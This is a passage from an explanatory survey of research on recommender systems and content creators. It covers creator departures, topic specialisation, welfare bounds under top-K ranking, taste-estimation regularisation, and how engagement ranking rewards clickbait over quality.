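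Here too, the collapse depends on all three creators quitting at once. If they quit one at a time, those who remained would gain viewers, and at least one would end up with enough to stay, whatever the order. Real creators lose patience at different times, so an overcrowded platform seems more likely to shrink to the number of creators its audience can support than to lose them all.

The second random result replaces the overcrowded market with a balanced one, in which the platform's recommendations exactly equal the total audience its creators need, so UK = Cā for U users and C creators. It also assumes two-dimensional vectors, a number of users that grows without limit, and a K greater than half of C. Under these assumptions, the ratio has an upper limit that depends on C and K. The figures below apply when the forward-looking algorithm almost always keeps somebody, as it did for most settings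 in the paper's simulations.

| Creators on the platform | Creators each user sees | Share of all users each creator needs | Upper limit on the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 56% | 0.239 |
| 10 | 6 | 60% | 0.0301 |
| 10 | 7 | 70% | 0.0015 |
| 15 | 8 | 53% | 0.252 |
| 20 | 11 | 55% | 0.0403 |

With ten creators and K = 6, the user-centric algorithm gets on average at most about 3% of the engagement it could have had. If the creators are numbered from 1 to 10 along the quarter circle, each user sees six consecutive creators. Creators 5 and 6 appear in every feed, so they are safe. The other eight form four pairs (1 and 7, 2 and 8, 3 and 9, 4 and 10), and each user sees exactly one member of each pair. A creator needs 60% of all users to stay, so at most one member of a pair can survive, and if the users split 55 to 45, neither does. The platform keeps six creators for the next period only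 if one member of every pair survives. The probability of this is at most 0.0301. Otherwise, every user leaves because she can no longer get six recommendations.

The ratio in the table thus mostly measures how often the platform collapses in its first period, under the same strict rule about K as before. The limit is also much looser for some combinations, such as nine creators with K = 5, where it allows the user-centric algorithm to keep nearly a quarter.

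Huttenlocher and colleagues ran simulations to test whether the pattern holds on small platforms and with fewer recommendations. For each setting, they generated 1,000 random platforms with ten-dimensional vectors and set ē at 60% of the average match between a random user and a random creator. In the first set, which used balanced markets with six creators, the user-centric algorithm did well when K was 1 or 2 and very badly when K was 5. Its performance fell as the number of users and the audience threshold rose together, steeply for K = 4 and 5 and more gently for K of 3 or less. In another set, with ten users and a threshold of 2K viewers, performance fell quickly as the number of creators rose from five, whenever K was greater than 1. A practical algorithm that considers creators avoided the poor results in the first set, keeping at least 80% of the best possible engagement.

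These simulations make the theorem's exact conditions less important, but they also show that the user-centric algorithm can be fairly safe, since it lost little when each user saw only one or two of six creators.

### How large an audience creators need

The balanced market, UK = Cā, is a harsh assumption because it means every creator needs at least the average audience, ā = UK/C, to stay. Any inequality in audiences therefore makes at least one creator leave. On real platforms, a few popular creators draw most of the traffic, as Hron and colleagues noted of YouTube. Nearly all the others must have audiences well below the average, yet many of them keep posting. If thresholds were low compared with the average, the user-centric algorithm would keep more creators, and with a threshold of zero it is optimal.

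The requirement that each user sees more than half of all creators is even less realistic for large social networks. X's feed has about 35 posts, and TikTok receives tens of millions of videos a day. The theorem might better describe a small community, such as people who post about a rare instrument in a minority language. If the community had eight creators, a fan could easily see most of them, and each creator might need most of the fans. But creators in such a community probably know their audience will be small and have other reasons for posting.

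The model also gives every creator the same threshold, but Huttenlocher and colleagues argue that this doesn't make it less general. Suppose one creator needs 3 viewers and another needs 10. They raise the first creator's threshold to 10 and add seven artificial users who like him and none of the other original creators. A few artificial creators fill the rest of those users' feeds. The original users and creators then behave as they did before, so the worst-case examples don't depend on equal thresholds. The argument doesn't cover the random results, because the artificial users need carefully chosen vectors, and a platform that includes them is no longer random.

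Evidence from real platforms only partly supports the assumption that creators leave once they fall below a fixed number of viewers. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025), a paper on the video platform Kwai, reports that creators who get less exposure and feedback typically become less active, which doesn't necessarily mean that they leave at a fixed threshold. In an experiment by Mummalaneni et al. (2026), most users of a social platform did not significantly change their behaviour when they received extra engagement, while some posted much more. If creators differ as much in how they react to losing an audience, a platform might need to protect only a minority of them. However, the experiment only added engagement, so it doesn't show how many creators would quit if they lost it.

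### Gradual departures

Other researchers have replaced the sharp threshold with smoother rules. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, let creators leave with a probability. A creator who receives a share x of all recommendations stays with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−100(x − 0.1))).

In the paper's example, 200 users in two equal groups each get a utility of 0.9 from a popular creator. A third group of 10 users gets 0.9 from a niche creator but only 0.2 from the popular one. The platform shows each user one creator, so ranking purely for users gives the niche creator 10 of the 210 recommendations, or 4.8%. At that share, his chance of staying is about half a percent. It would be 12% at a share of 8%, and 88% at a share of 12%. Once he leaves, the small group's utility falls from 0.9 to 0.2.

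Users in this example never leave, so the harm goes no further. The niche group loses more than three quarters of its benefit, but the platform's total falls by less than 4%, from 189 to 182. A company that watches only total engagement might hardly notice. This outcome seems more realistic than an empty platform, although the formula is still close to a sharp threshold.

Kiyohara, Yao and Dean (2025), in *Policy Design for Two-sided Platforms with Participation Dynamics*, criticise models of departure for ignoring growth. They work with groups of creators and users whose sizes can rise as well as fall. If λ is the current size of a creator group and λ̄(e) is the size that its present exposure e can support, then the size in the next period is

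(1 − η)λ + ηλ̄(e),

where η sets the speed of adjustment. With η = 0.2, a group of 100 creators whose exposure supports only 50 shrinks to 90, then to 82, and so on. User groups follow the same kind of rule, with satisfaction in place of exposure. A larger group of creators also produces better content, because the platform has more to choose from.

Kiyohara and colleagues prove that the user-centric rule is optimal in this model if all the relationships are linear and an extra creator improves every group's content equally. It can fail if the groups differ. For instance, one group's content might be mediocre today but become excellent with more creators, and the rule never gives that group the exposure it needs to grow. Huttenlocher and colleagues' model has no such lost opportunities because content in it cannot improve.

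The paper's two computer experiments gave different results on how much this matters. With invented tastes, the user-centric rule lost creators over time and did worse than recommending at random. With tastes estimated from KuaiRec, a dataset on 1,411 viewers and 3,326 videos, it beat random recommendations and roughly matched a policy that planned ahead, though a mixture of the user-centric and planning policies did slightly better than either. Even in the second experiment, only the tastes came from real data, and Kiyohara and colleagues had to assume how quickly groups grow and shrink. Still, the second result is a reason not to treat the worst-case theorem as a forecast.

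### Newcomers and changes of topic

Huttenlocher and colleagues argue that a slow stream of new users wouldn't prevent these losses. In the example where everyone leaves, the specialists quit after the first period, so users who join later can't help them. For the example where departures follow one another in a chain, they replace each user with r identical users, multiply the audience threshold by r, and let r more users arrive at random positions. The chain would stop only if nearly all the newcomers landed close to the same creator. This is very unlikely on a long line, so the chain continues almost as before.

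This reply covers new users but not new creators, who could make more difference. Suppose that in Maya's example a new travel creator joins at the start of every period. He gets the two travel fans, quits because two viewers are too few, and another takes his place. The travel fans stay because they always have something to watch, Maya watches sports, and engagement remains at 5.87, higher than under the forward-looking algorithm. The platform then relies on creators who join hoping for an audience and soon give up. This can last only while enough beginners with the right interests keep arriving and their videos are as good as those of the creators they replace.

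Creators can also adapt before they quit, but the model keeps their vectors fixed. The travel creator in the first example needs one more viewer to stay. If he moved 31 degrees towards sports, perhaps by covering cycling holidays, his match with Maya would rise from 0.5 to 0.875, just above the sports creator's 0.866. His two travel fans would still have a match of 0.86 and would stay. The user-centric algorithm would then show Maya his videos, even though it doesn't account for whether he stays, and total engagement would be 5.59, higher than the 5.5 the forward-looking algorithm gets with fixed topics. The sports creator might respond by moving towards Maya too, and the outcome would then depend on where both creators stopped.

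## Do creators specialise or make the same content?

If a travel creator and a sports creator can both change topics, they may never settle on what to make. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Recommendation Systems with Strategic Content Providers*, Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz (2018) showed that sending each user to the best match can leave creators without any stable set of choices, even when there are only two creators.

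### Topics that never settle

In their model, each creator picks one item from a finite list and earns one unit whenever the platform shows that item to a user. The game used in their proof has three topics and three users. With invented numbers, the matches might look like this.

| | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Gardening | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Knitting | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

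At least one of the two creators always has a reason to switch topics, because the topics beat each other in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Gardening beats cooking by two users to one, knitting beats gardening, and cooking beats knitting. If the creators choose different topics, the one with a single viewer can get two by switching to the topic that beats his rival's. If they choose the same topic, they have at most 1.5 viewers each, and either can get two by switching.

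Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz also proved that no fair ranking rule that always shows something can guarantee a stable set of choices. They call a rule fair if it gives no exposure to items that are worthless to the user, treats equally good items equally, decides each user's feed without regard to who else is on the platform, and shows the best match more often than anything else. They count softmax among the rules that cannot guarantee stability. An equilibrium does exist if creators can choose topics at random, because John Nash's theorem guarantees one in any game with finitely many players and options. In this game, each creator would choose each topic a third of the time.

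Whether creators chase one another also depends on which content vectors are allowed. Suppose each vector has length 1 and two coordinates, which can be negative, so content can lie anywhere on a circle. If three users are equally spaced around it, then wherever one creator settles, the other can find a place closer to two of the users, so no pair of positions is stable. If the coordinates can't be negative, content is limited to a quarter of the circle, which has two ends and a middle. With users at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, both creators settle at 45, because neither can move without giving up the middle user. This matches the classic result that two competing shops on a street both end up at the centre.

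Hron and colleagues proved that, under top-1 ranking, two creators always have a stable pair of positions if vectors are non-negative and two-dimensional. This is not guaranteed if the vectors can have negative entries or more than two dimensions. Engineers choose between non-negative and unconstrained vectors for accuracy or convenience, and they may not know that the choice affects creators.

### A rule that sometimes shows nothing

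Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz restore stability by letting the platform sometimes show nothing. Under their rule, the platform draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each user, then picks at random among the items whose match with that user is at least that high. If no item qualifies, it shows nothing. A creator's chance of exposure equals their Shapley value, a standard way to divide a joint result according to how much each participant adds to it on average. Here the joint result is the user's best available match.

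In the three-topic game, two creators with different topics now expect 1.25 viewers each, while two with the same topic expect 0.75 each, so any pair of different topics is stable. In every game of this kind, creators who keep making changes that benefit themselves eventually reach a stable outcome.

The Shapley rule can also improve what creators make. In another of the paper's examples, creator 2 has one possible item, with matches of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 for three users. Creator 1 can make item A (0.1, 0.9, 0.2) or item B (0.8, 0.7, 0.9). Under top-1 ranking he makes A, because it narrowly wins two users and B would win only one. The users' matches then add up to 2.0. Under the Shapley rule he expects 0.7 viewers from A and 1.6 from B, so he makes B, and the total rises to 2.145. Narrowly beating a rival now gains a creator little, because a close second gets nearly as much exposure as the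 winner.

Users still get less than they could. If the platform had item B and ranked by best match, the total would be 2.6. The Shapley rule gives a lower total because it sometimes shows weaker matches or leaves places empty. In other games, the loss to users has no upper limit under either the Shapley rule or top-1 ranking. *From Recommendation Systems to Facility Location Games* (2018) points out that Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz did not include users' benefit among the conditions from which they derived their rule. Their running example is an app that decides whether to interrupt its users with an advertisement, where an empty place may be best for the user. In that case they can bound the loss at a factor of four. The rule seems a poor fit for a social feed, which has plenty of acceptable posts to fill an empty place.

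### When is it worth pleasing everyone?

The models so far have held quality fixed. In Jagadeesan and colleagues' model, creators choose quality too, as the length ‖p‖ of their content's vector p. Making the content costs ‖p‖ᵇ, where b (the paper's β) determines how steeply the cost rises with length. Each user goes to the creator whose content vector has the highest dot product with the user's own vector, and earns that creator one unit.

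No creator can commit to a single vector in this model. If two creators tie for a user, either can win her with a tiny improvement. If nobody ties, a creator who is winning can cut quality slightly and keep his audience. In equilibrium, every creator therefore picks a vector at random from the same distribution. Jagadeesan and colleagues say that creators specialise if this distribution contains more than one direction, or genre.

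Suppose one group of users wants sports and another wants travel, and their preferences are at right angles. A sports or travel video of quality 1 costs 1 to make. A video that gives both groups that quality has the vector (1, 1) and length √2, so it costs 2 to the power b/2. This equals the cost of two separate videos when b = 2, but rises to 4 when b = 4, so nobody would want to make the combined video. The threshold for specialisation is b = 2.

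The same reasoning works when tastes overlap. Let two users, one for each group, have vectors an angle θ apart, and suppose every creator works in the genre halfway between them. Competition then pushes quality up until profit is zero. This happens when a creator with quality q wins both users with probability qᵇ/2, because his expected audience of qᵇ exactly covers his cost. Now one creator turns his content by an angle φ towards the first user. His score with her rises, his score with the other user falls, and his chance of winning each one changes with the b-th power of the score. For every unit he spends, he now expects an audience of

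½ [ (cos(θ/2 − φ) / cos(θ/2))ᵇ + (cos(θ/2 + φ) / cos(θ/2))ᵇ ].

He gains if this is more than 1. For a small turn, it is approximately 1 + (b/2)φ²[(b − 1)tan²(θ/2) − 1], so turning pays when

b > 1 + 1/tan²(θ/2) = 2/(1 − cos θ).

When the groups are 60 degrees apart, the threshold is 4. The table shows what happens to a creator who turns 10 degrees away from the middle.

| Cost exponent b | Chance of winning the nearer user, relative to before | Chance of winning the other user, relative to before | Expected audience per unit of cost |
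|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.18 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 1.39 | 0.61 | 0.999 |
| 8 | 1.92 | 0.37 | 1.15 |

The more alike the two groups are, the steeper costs must be before creators stop trying to please both. The threshold is 2 when the groups are 90 degrees apart and about 15 when they are 30 degrees apart.

Jagadeesan and colleagues give a geometric condition that covers any number of users. Each vector of length 1 or less produces a list of scores, one per user, with each score raised to the power b. A single-genre equilibrium exists if and only if no average of these lists has a higher product of scores than the best single list. With two users at right angles and b = 4, the best single list is (1/4, 1/4), with a product of 1/16. Averaging the lists (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives (1/2, 1/2), with a product of 1/4, so creators specialise.

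This condition doesn't depend on the number of creators, so more competition alone won't produce variety. How the platform represents tastes does matter. When Jagadeesan and colleagues estimated the threshold from MovieLens film ratings, it generally fell as they gave the vectors more dimensions, because users then looked less alike. Nobody has measured b for real creators, so the theory can't yet predict which side of the threshold a given platform is on.

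### Why specialists can make a profit

When creators all work in one genre, they make no profit on average, no matter how few of them there are. Slightly better content wins the whole audience, so they keep raising quality until making the content costs as much as the audience is worth.

Jagadeesan and colleagues found an equilibrium for two creators and two users whose tastes are at right angles, with b of at least 2. Both creators always produce the same quality, (2/b)^(1/b), and choose their genre at random from the range between the two tastes. Each has a cost of 2/b and expects to win one user, which leaves a profit of 1 − 2/b. With b = 4, cost and profit are both 0.5. If one creator then raised quality by 10%, their expected audience would grow to at most 1.21, but their cost would rise to 0.73, so their profit would fall to at most 0.48. A small improvement wins few extra users because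 the rival is usually making something different.

The same contrast appears in ordinary markets, where sellers of distinct goods can keep profits that sellers of identical goods would compete away. Specialisation gives users content closer to their taste, but it also gives creators less reason to make that content good, and Jagadeesan and colleagues leave open which effect is larger. Profit should make creators less likely to leave, since someone who only just covers his costs has little reason to stay when his audience shrinks. But P creators can share at most the N units that N users are worth, so their average profit is at most N/P, and this limit falls when the number of creators grows faster than the number of users.

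### Randomness in the ranking pushes creators together

In a model where creators compete for exposure and quality is held fixed, Hron and colleagues found that creators make more similar content when softmax ranking is less sharp.

Suppose 100 users form two equal groups whose tastes are at right angles, and four creators all make content halfway between them, so each has 25 viewers. If one creator moves all the way to one group's taste, the size of their audience depends on the sharpness β.

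| Sharpness β | Viewers if he stays in the middle | Viewers if he serves one group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 22 |
| 4 | 25 | 27 |
| 10 | 25 | 43 |

At β = 1, a creator who specialises in one group reaches it only slightly more often than before, which doesn't make up for the viewers he loses in the other group. At β = 10, he gets most of the viewers in the group he chooses. The other creators then have the same reason to specialise, and the creators end up divided between the two groups.

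Hron and colleagues proved more generally that if the ranking is random enough, no creator can gain more than a tiny amount by moving away from the average taste of all users. When the ranking is less random, creators seek out niches. They often place themselves slightly to one side of their audience, between those users and the nearest competitor, which Hron and colleagues call "protective positioning".

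Their simulations with MovieLens and the music dataset LastFM followed this pattern. At a sharpness of 1, the lowest they tried, the creators gathered at one point, whether there were 10 or 100 of them. Because the simulated creators improved their content in small steps, the method finds positions where no small change would help a creator, but it could miss a larger change that would. Hron and colleagues also found that the content leaned more towards the tastes of men, who made up 71% of the MovieLens users, when they used vectors with 50 dimensions instead of three.

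Exploration may help keep niche creators, but if the platform explores by making the whole ranking more random, it weakens the reward for being someone's best match, and creators drift towards the average. A rule like X's cold-start boost should cause much less of this drift because it changes only one place in the feed.

### Dividing topics in proportion to demand

Acharya, Vangala and colleagues (2024), in *Producers Equilibria and Dynamics in Engagement-Driven Recommender Systems*, replaced exposure with engagement as the creator's reward. Each creator divides a fixed budget of content among the positions of the vector, which act as topics but may not correspond to ones with names. A creator's payoff from a user is the probability that the platform shows the user that creator's content, multiplied by how well the content matches the user.

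In equilibrium, these creators never spread themselves over several topics. A better match with a user raises both the creator's chance of being shown and the engagement once shown, so the payoff grows more than proportionally with the match. Suppose two topics are equally popular, each user cares about only one of them, and the platform shows creators in proportion to their match. If the other creators' matches with each user add up to 1, a creator who puts everything into one topic gets 1 × 1/2 = 0.5 from each of its fans and nothing from fans of the other. Splitting the effort evenly brings in 0.5 × 0.5/1.5 = 0.17 from each user, so one fan of each topic together yield 0.33 instead of 0.5. Under softmax, the proof also needs enough competing content on the platform.

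With single-minded users and proportional exposure, Acharya and colleagues found exactly how the creators divide. If topic f has m_f fans and n_f creators, the division is stable when

n_f / m_f ≤ (n_g + 1) / m_g for every pair of topics f and g.

In other words, no creator can get more viewers by switching to another topic and sharing its fans with the creators already there. Apart from rounding, each topic gets creators in proportion to its fans. In the earlier example of 80 sports fans and 20 travel fans, two creators both chose sports. With ten creators, eight make sports and two make travel, and each has ten viewers. A sports creator who switched would have 6.7 viewers, and a travel creator who switched would have 8.9. The travel fans are certain to get a creator once there are at least five creators, because if all five made sports, each would have only 16 viewers and could get 20 by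 switching to travel. On a platform with millions of creators, even a very small topic should attract a creator, provided it has enough fans to make the work worthwhile.

Under softmax ranking, creators specialised only when the ranking was sharp. In experiments with 100 creators and user tastes based on MovieLens data, all the creators chose the single most valuable topic when the ranking was nearly random, and they spread out as it became sharper. Both creators and users did best under the sharpest softmax ranking, though it was slightly less stable. When Acharya and colleagues let creators take turns improving their choices, the process settled in all 360 trials at moderate and low sharpness, but in only 342 at the highest sharpness and 269 under pure top-1 ranking.

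### How much can users lose?

A guarantee about equilibrium is of little use if creators may never reach one. The bound on top-K recommendation by Yao and colleagues also covers creators who learn by trial and error and never settle, as long as they do about as well over time as they would have by sticking to the best single choice.

The bound compares two totals of user welfare. One is the most that the same creators could provide if somebody assigned their topics. The other is what users get when creators compete for engagement. Each user sees K items and picks the one she likes best, where her liking is the predicted match, between 0 and 1, plus random noise for everything the platform can't predict. Let τ be the level of the noise and B = e^(1/τ). Yao and colleagues proved that the best total is less than 1 + 1/c times the competitive one, where

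c = B log(B + K − 1) / [(B + K − 1) log((B + K − 1)/K)].

Since c is at least 1, users always keep more than half of the best total. When K and τ are large, the factor is close to 1 + 1/((1 + τ) log K). Yao and colleagues also constructed cases that nearly reach the bound, so it cannot be tightened much.

Part of the guarantee's apparent strength for long lists and noisy choices comes from how the model counts welfare. A user choosing among K items benefits from picking the one with the most favourable random noise, even if none matches her taste. This benefit equals τ log K, whatever creators make. The table compares the guarantee with the welfare from K irrelevant items, both as shares of the welfare from K perfect matches.

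| Items shown (K) | Guaranteed share, τ = 0.1 | Irrelevant items, τ = 0.1 | Guaranteed share, τ = 1 | Irrelevant items, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| 5 | 54% | 14% | 72% | 62% |
| 10 | 56% | 19% | 78% | 70% |
| 100 | 65% | 32% | 88% | 82% |

A guarantee of 88% at τ = 1 is weak evidence about whether creators make what users want. The guarantee at τ = 0.1 is more informative, but it allows a loss of over a third even with 100 items. Simulated markets did better than the bound. At τ = 0.1 with five creators, the worst of ten markets reached 58% of the best total when users saw one item and 70% when they saw five.

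Yao and colleagues also conclude that no other rule that shows at most K items can serve users much better than top-K does in its worst equilibrium, and that the possible advantage shrinks as K grows. A platform concerned only with topic choice therefore has limited reason to rank in any other way.

All of this depends on rewarding engagement. Suppose 100 casual users each get a value of 0.02 from any generic video, and 10 enthusiasts each get 1 from a specialist video and nothing from a generic one. One creator can make only generic videos. Another can make either kind, and the platform shows each user the single best match. If the second creator wants viewers, he makes generic videos, because they bring him 50 casual users instead of 10 enthusiasts, and total welfare is 2. If he wants engagement, he makes specialist videos, because they earn him 10 instead of 1, and total welfare is 12.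 The ratio between the two totals grows without limit as the value casual users get approaches zero. Yao and colleagues proved that competition for exposure can reduce welfare by an unlimited factor when K is 1 or when choices have almost no noise.

### Why a mild loss and a total collapse are both possible

Huttenlocher and colleagues proved that user-centric ranking can lose all of the achievable value, while Yao and colleagues proved that it always keeps more than half. Both results are correct because Huttenlocher and colleagues assume that creators care only about audience size, while Yao and colleagues assume that they care about engagement. Huttenlocher and colleagues suggest that this difference "may explain the contrasting results".

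The reward can't be the whole explanation, because the four-creator example where everyone leaves has the same outcome when creators are rewarded by engagement instead of viewer count. Suppose creators stay if they receive at least 2 units of engagement. The user-centric algorithm gives each specialist two viewers, whose matches with him add up to 1.87, so both specialists quit. No user can then get three recommendations, and the platform empties. Under the forward-looking algorithm, every creator gets at least 2.36 and stays.

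The possibility that creators leave matters more. In Yao and colleagues' model, creators stay however little they earn, and the bound compares what they make with what the same group could have made. A travel creator with too few viewers may switch to sports, but he never leaves the platform.

| | Creators always stay | Creators can leave |
|---|---|---|
| **Creators want engagement** | Users keep more than half of the best total | Everyone may leave |
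| **Creators want viewers** | The loss can be unlimited if K = 1 or choices have almost no noise | Everyone may leave |

The two models also differ in how the number of recommendations, K, affects the user. In Yao and colleagues' model, she picks one item and ignores the rest, so a larger K can only help her. Huttenlocher and colleagues assume that she leaves if even one of the K recommendations is poor, so a larger K makes the platform more likely to lose her. Someone who doesn't mind scrolling past a dull video is closer to the user in Yao and colleagues' model.

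Which result matters more to a platform depends on how close its creators are to quitting. The mild result applies to established creators who earn well above their costs, since the main concern with them is which topics they choose. The bound guarantees nothing for small creators who are already considering quitting.

### Estimating tastes when creators respond

Most of these models assume that the platform knows what users like. In practice, it estimates their tastes from limited and noisy data. *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2025) examines how the platform should make these estimates when creators respond to them.

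The platform in their model knows the content vectors vⱼ and has a noisy rating Rⱼ of each item from the user. It chooses the estimate u that minimises

Σⱼ (Rⱼ − u·vⱼ)² + λ‖u‖².

The second term, called regularisation, pulls the estimate towards zero. This makes the estimate less sensitive to noise (lower variance) but wrong on average (higher bias). The platform chooses λ, the strength of the pull.

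Their illustration has nine items of trend content and one item of niche content, represented by vectors at right angles. One user prefers trend content, with true tastes of (0.8, 0.6), and another prefers niche content, with true tastes of (0.6, 0.8). Apart from noise, the formula multiplies the trend estimate by 9/(9 + λ) and the niche estimate by 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, the trend estimate shrinks by 10%, while the niche estimate shrinks by half because it is based on only one rating. The estimate for the user who prefers niche content becomes (0.54, 0.40), so the platform wrongly concludes that she prefers trend content.

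The next table shows each user's average match with the top recommendation, using the paper's noise level (a standard deviation of 0.2). With the fixed catalogue, the platform can offer only pure trend or pure niche items. When creators adapt, Wang and colleagues prove that in equilibrium at least one creator exactly matches the platform's estimate of the user's taste.

| Regularisation λ | Fixed catalogue: trend lover | Fixed catalogue: niche lover | Creators adapt: trend lover | Creators adapt: niche lover |
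|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Very large | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.71 |

With a fixed catalogue, regularisation helps the trend lover, because without it noise leads the platform to send her the niche item about 17% of the time. Overestimating her liking for the trend does no harm, since she gets the same trend item either way. Once creators adapt, the overestimate matters because they make content to fit it, and the best regularisation strength λ for her falls from 1 or more to about zero. The niche lover is better off with little regularisation whether or not creators adapt.

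Wang and colleagues prove that this difference grows with the catalogue. If content is fixed and ratings are noisy enough, the lower bound on the best regularisation for a trend lover rises in proportion to the number of items. When creators adapt, the upper bound rises only slightly faster than the square root of that number. In simulations with 400 trend-leaning users and ten creators, the best λ was 10 or more for fixed content, but 1 or less when creators adapted, under all four reward schemes they tried. The best regularisation was also weaker with adapting creators in simulations based on MovieLens and on Amazon's video reviews.

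The result assumes that creators can find out what the platform has inferred about users and match it exactly. Hron and colleagues considered this the least realistic assumption in their own model. If creators adapt slowly, a platform that tests a lower λ for a few weeks will mostly measure the effect on its existing catalogue. The trend-loving majority of users will seem worse off, so the platform may reject a change that would have improved what creators make later.

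## Does ranking by engagement reward quality or clickbait?

In Wang and colleagues' model, creators make whatever fits the platform's estimate of a user's taste. Real platforms mostly estimate engagement, so creators who tailor their work to that estimate serve users well only if users engage with things that are good for them.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether Twitter users wanted to see the tweets its algorithm chose. For each of 806 American users, they collected the first ten tweets in the algorithmic feed and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. The users rated all the tweets in random order. On average, they wanted to see the algorithm's tweets only slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, and they wanted its political tweets less,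 by 0.18. The algorithm's tweets were also angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform.

Engagement and user welfare can therefore diverge even when the set of posts is fixed. If creators respond to the ranking, this gap also affects what they make.

### Why better videos carry more tricks

*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models how creators respond to ranking by engagement. Creators in the model can raise engagement by improving quality, which users like, or by using tricks, which users dislike. A trick might be a misleading thumbnail, an outraged tone, or a stream of small temptations that keeps people watching after they stop enjoying it.

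Each creator chooses a quality q and an amount of tricks g. In the simplest version of the model:

- engagement is q + g
- the user's benefit is α + q − g/t
- the creator's cost is q + γg.

Here α is the benefit from a video made with no effort, t is the user's tolerance for tricks, and γ is the effort tricks take relative to quality. Tricks take less effort than quality, so γ is at least 0 and less than 1. A user rejects any video that would leave her worse off than watching nothing. Among the videos she would accept, the platform shows her the one with the highest engagement, and its creator earns 1.

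Suppose a video has some quality and leaves the user with a positive benefit. Its creator can replace a little of the quality with the same amount of tricks. Engagement stays the same and the cost falls by 1 − γ for each unit replaced, so the creator keeps going until the user is about to walk away or there is no quality left to replace. Every video with any quality in it therefore satisfies

g = t(α + q).

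The best videos in the model also have the most tricks, because a creator who adds more tricks has to add quality too, or the user will leave. Immorlica and colleagues proved that quality and tricks rise together in any equilibrium, even under much more general costs and preferences, provided that tricks cost something and all users have the same tolerance for them. If tolerances differ, this holds only among videos aimed at the same kind of user.

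The argument assumes that users can recognise a bad video before they watch it. *After One-Click Video* (2026) describes creators who avoid this check by perfecting the cover and the first three seconds, which largely determine how a video does with its trial audience. When a platform measures success that early, these tricks can work even if the video isn't good. In a toy model from the paper, new content grows threefold, all the added videos just pass the trial, and good videos end up as only about 7% of the top pool.

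### The Twitter test

Immorlica and colleagues tested their prediction on data from Milli and colleagues, which contain 1,730 completed surveys, including repeat surveys from some people. They used the anger that readers saw in a tweet, on a scale from 0 to 4, to measure tricks, and the number of likes to measure quality. The table shows the rank correlation between the two.

| | All tweets | Political | Not political |
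|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic feed | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Most recent tweets | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.004 |

All the correlations except the last are statistically significant, but they are weak. Immorlica and colleagues suggest this may be because people rate anger differently. In the algorithmic feed, the correlation is higher for all tweets together than for political tweets or other tweets separately, so part of it is probably due to political tweets being both angrier and more liked than others.

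The bigger problem is that the test uses likes to measure quality. A like is a form of engagement, and in the model, tricks raise engagement directly. If anger simply attracts likes, the data would look the same even if no angry tweet had taken any effort to write. The test is therefore consistent with the theory but can't distinguish the theory from the simpler explanation that anger gets attention. Likes also depend on how many followers the author has.

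Other evidence suggests that engagement is a poor guide to quality. Mosleh, Allen and Rand examined nearly 11 million posts with news links on seven platforms and found that when the same person shared several links, the lower-quality ones drew more engagement, according to ScienceBlog's *Lower Quality News Gets More Clicks Across Platforms*. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, by Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), describes a workshop for staff from seven large platforms. Many of them reported that quality scores and predicted engagement were negatively related, especially for political and health content. The model would predict a positive relationship if all users had the same tolerance, because the most engaging videos would also be the best.

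### Making tricks more expensive

A platform that tries to improve its content by making tricks harder can make that content worse instead. It might, for instance, keep its ranking formula secret so that creators have to find out what works. Immorlica and colleagues proved that if all users have the same tolerance and α is greater than −1, the average quality of what users watch falls as tricks take more effort, as long as tricks still take less effort than quality.

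Being shown is worth 1 to a creator, so no creator spends more than 1 on a video. Competition forces creators to use as many tricks as users will tolerate, and the more they spend on tricks, the less they have left for quality.

The table gives the equilibrium averages for two creators when users have α = 1 and t = 1. These users get a benefit of 1 from a video made with no effort.

| Ranking | Cost of tricks (γ) | Quality watched | Tricks watched | User's benefit |
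|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0 |
| Engagement | 0.2 | 0.39 | 1.38 | 0.01 |
| Engagement | 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.06 | 0.08 |
| Engagement | Above 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 1.67 |
| Quality | Any | 0.67 | 0 | 1.67 |
| Random | Any above 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

As γ rises from 0 to 0.5, quality falls by almost four fifths, but creators also use fewer tricks, and users end up slightly better off. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that platforms may improve quality by publishing their algorithms, as Twitter did in 2023, because this makes tricks easier. In this example, publication would raise quality, but users would not benefit because creators would add enough tricks to cancel the improvement.

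The fourth row goes beyond the paper, which always assumes that raising engagement takes less effort through tricks than through quality. Once tricks take more effort, creators stop using them, and the outcome is the same as if the platform could rank by quality directly. A platform that can make tricks only moderately hard may therefore see quality fall, while one that can make them very hard gets both high quality and satisfied users.

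### Worse than random

The second surprising result in the table is that users get a benefit of 1 from random recommendations and almost nothing from engagement ranking. When the platform picks at random among acceptable videos, neither quality nor tricks improve a creator's chances, so creators put no effort into either. Users then get plain videos, which in this example are still worth watching. Under engagement ranking, creators work much harder, but their tricks cancel out nearly everything users would have gained.

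Immorlica and colleagues proved that if all users have the same tolerance and α is positive, engagement ranking is always worse for them than random ranking. If α is zero or negative, users get nothing under either rule. With two kinds of user, either rule can be better for users. In a version of the model based on watch time, engagement ranking did better than random when the two tolerances were fairly close and worse when they were far apart.

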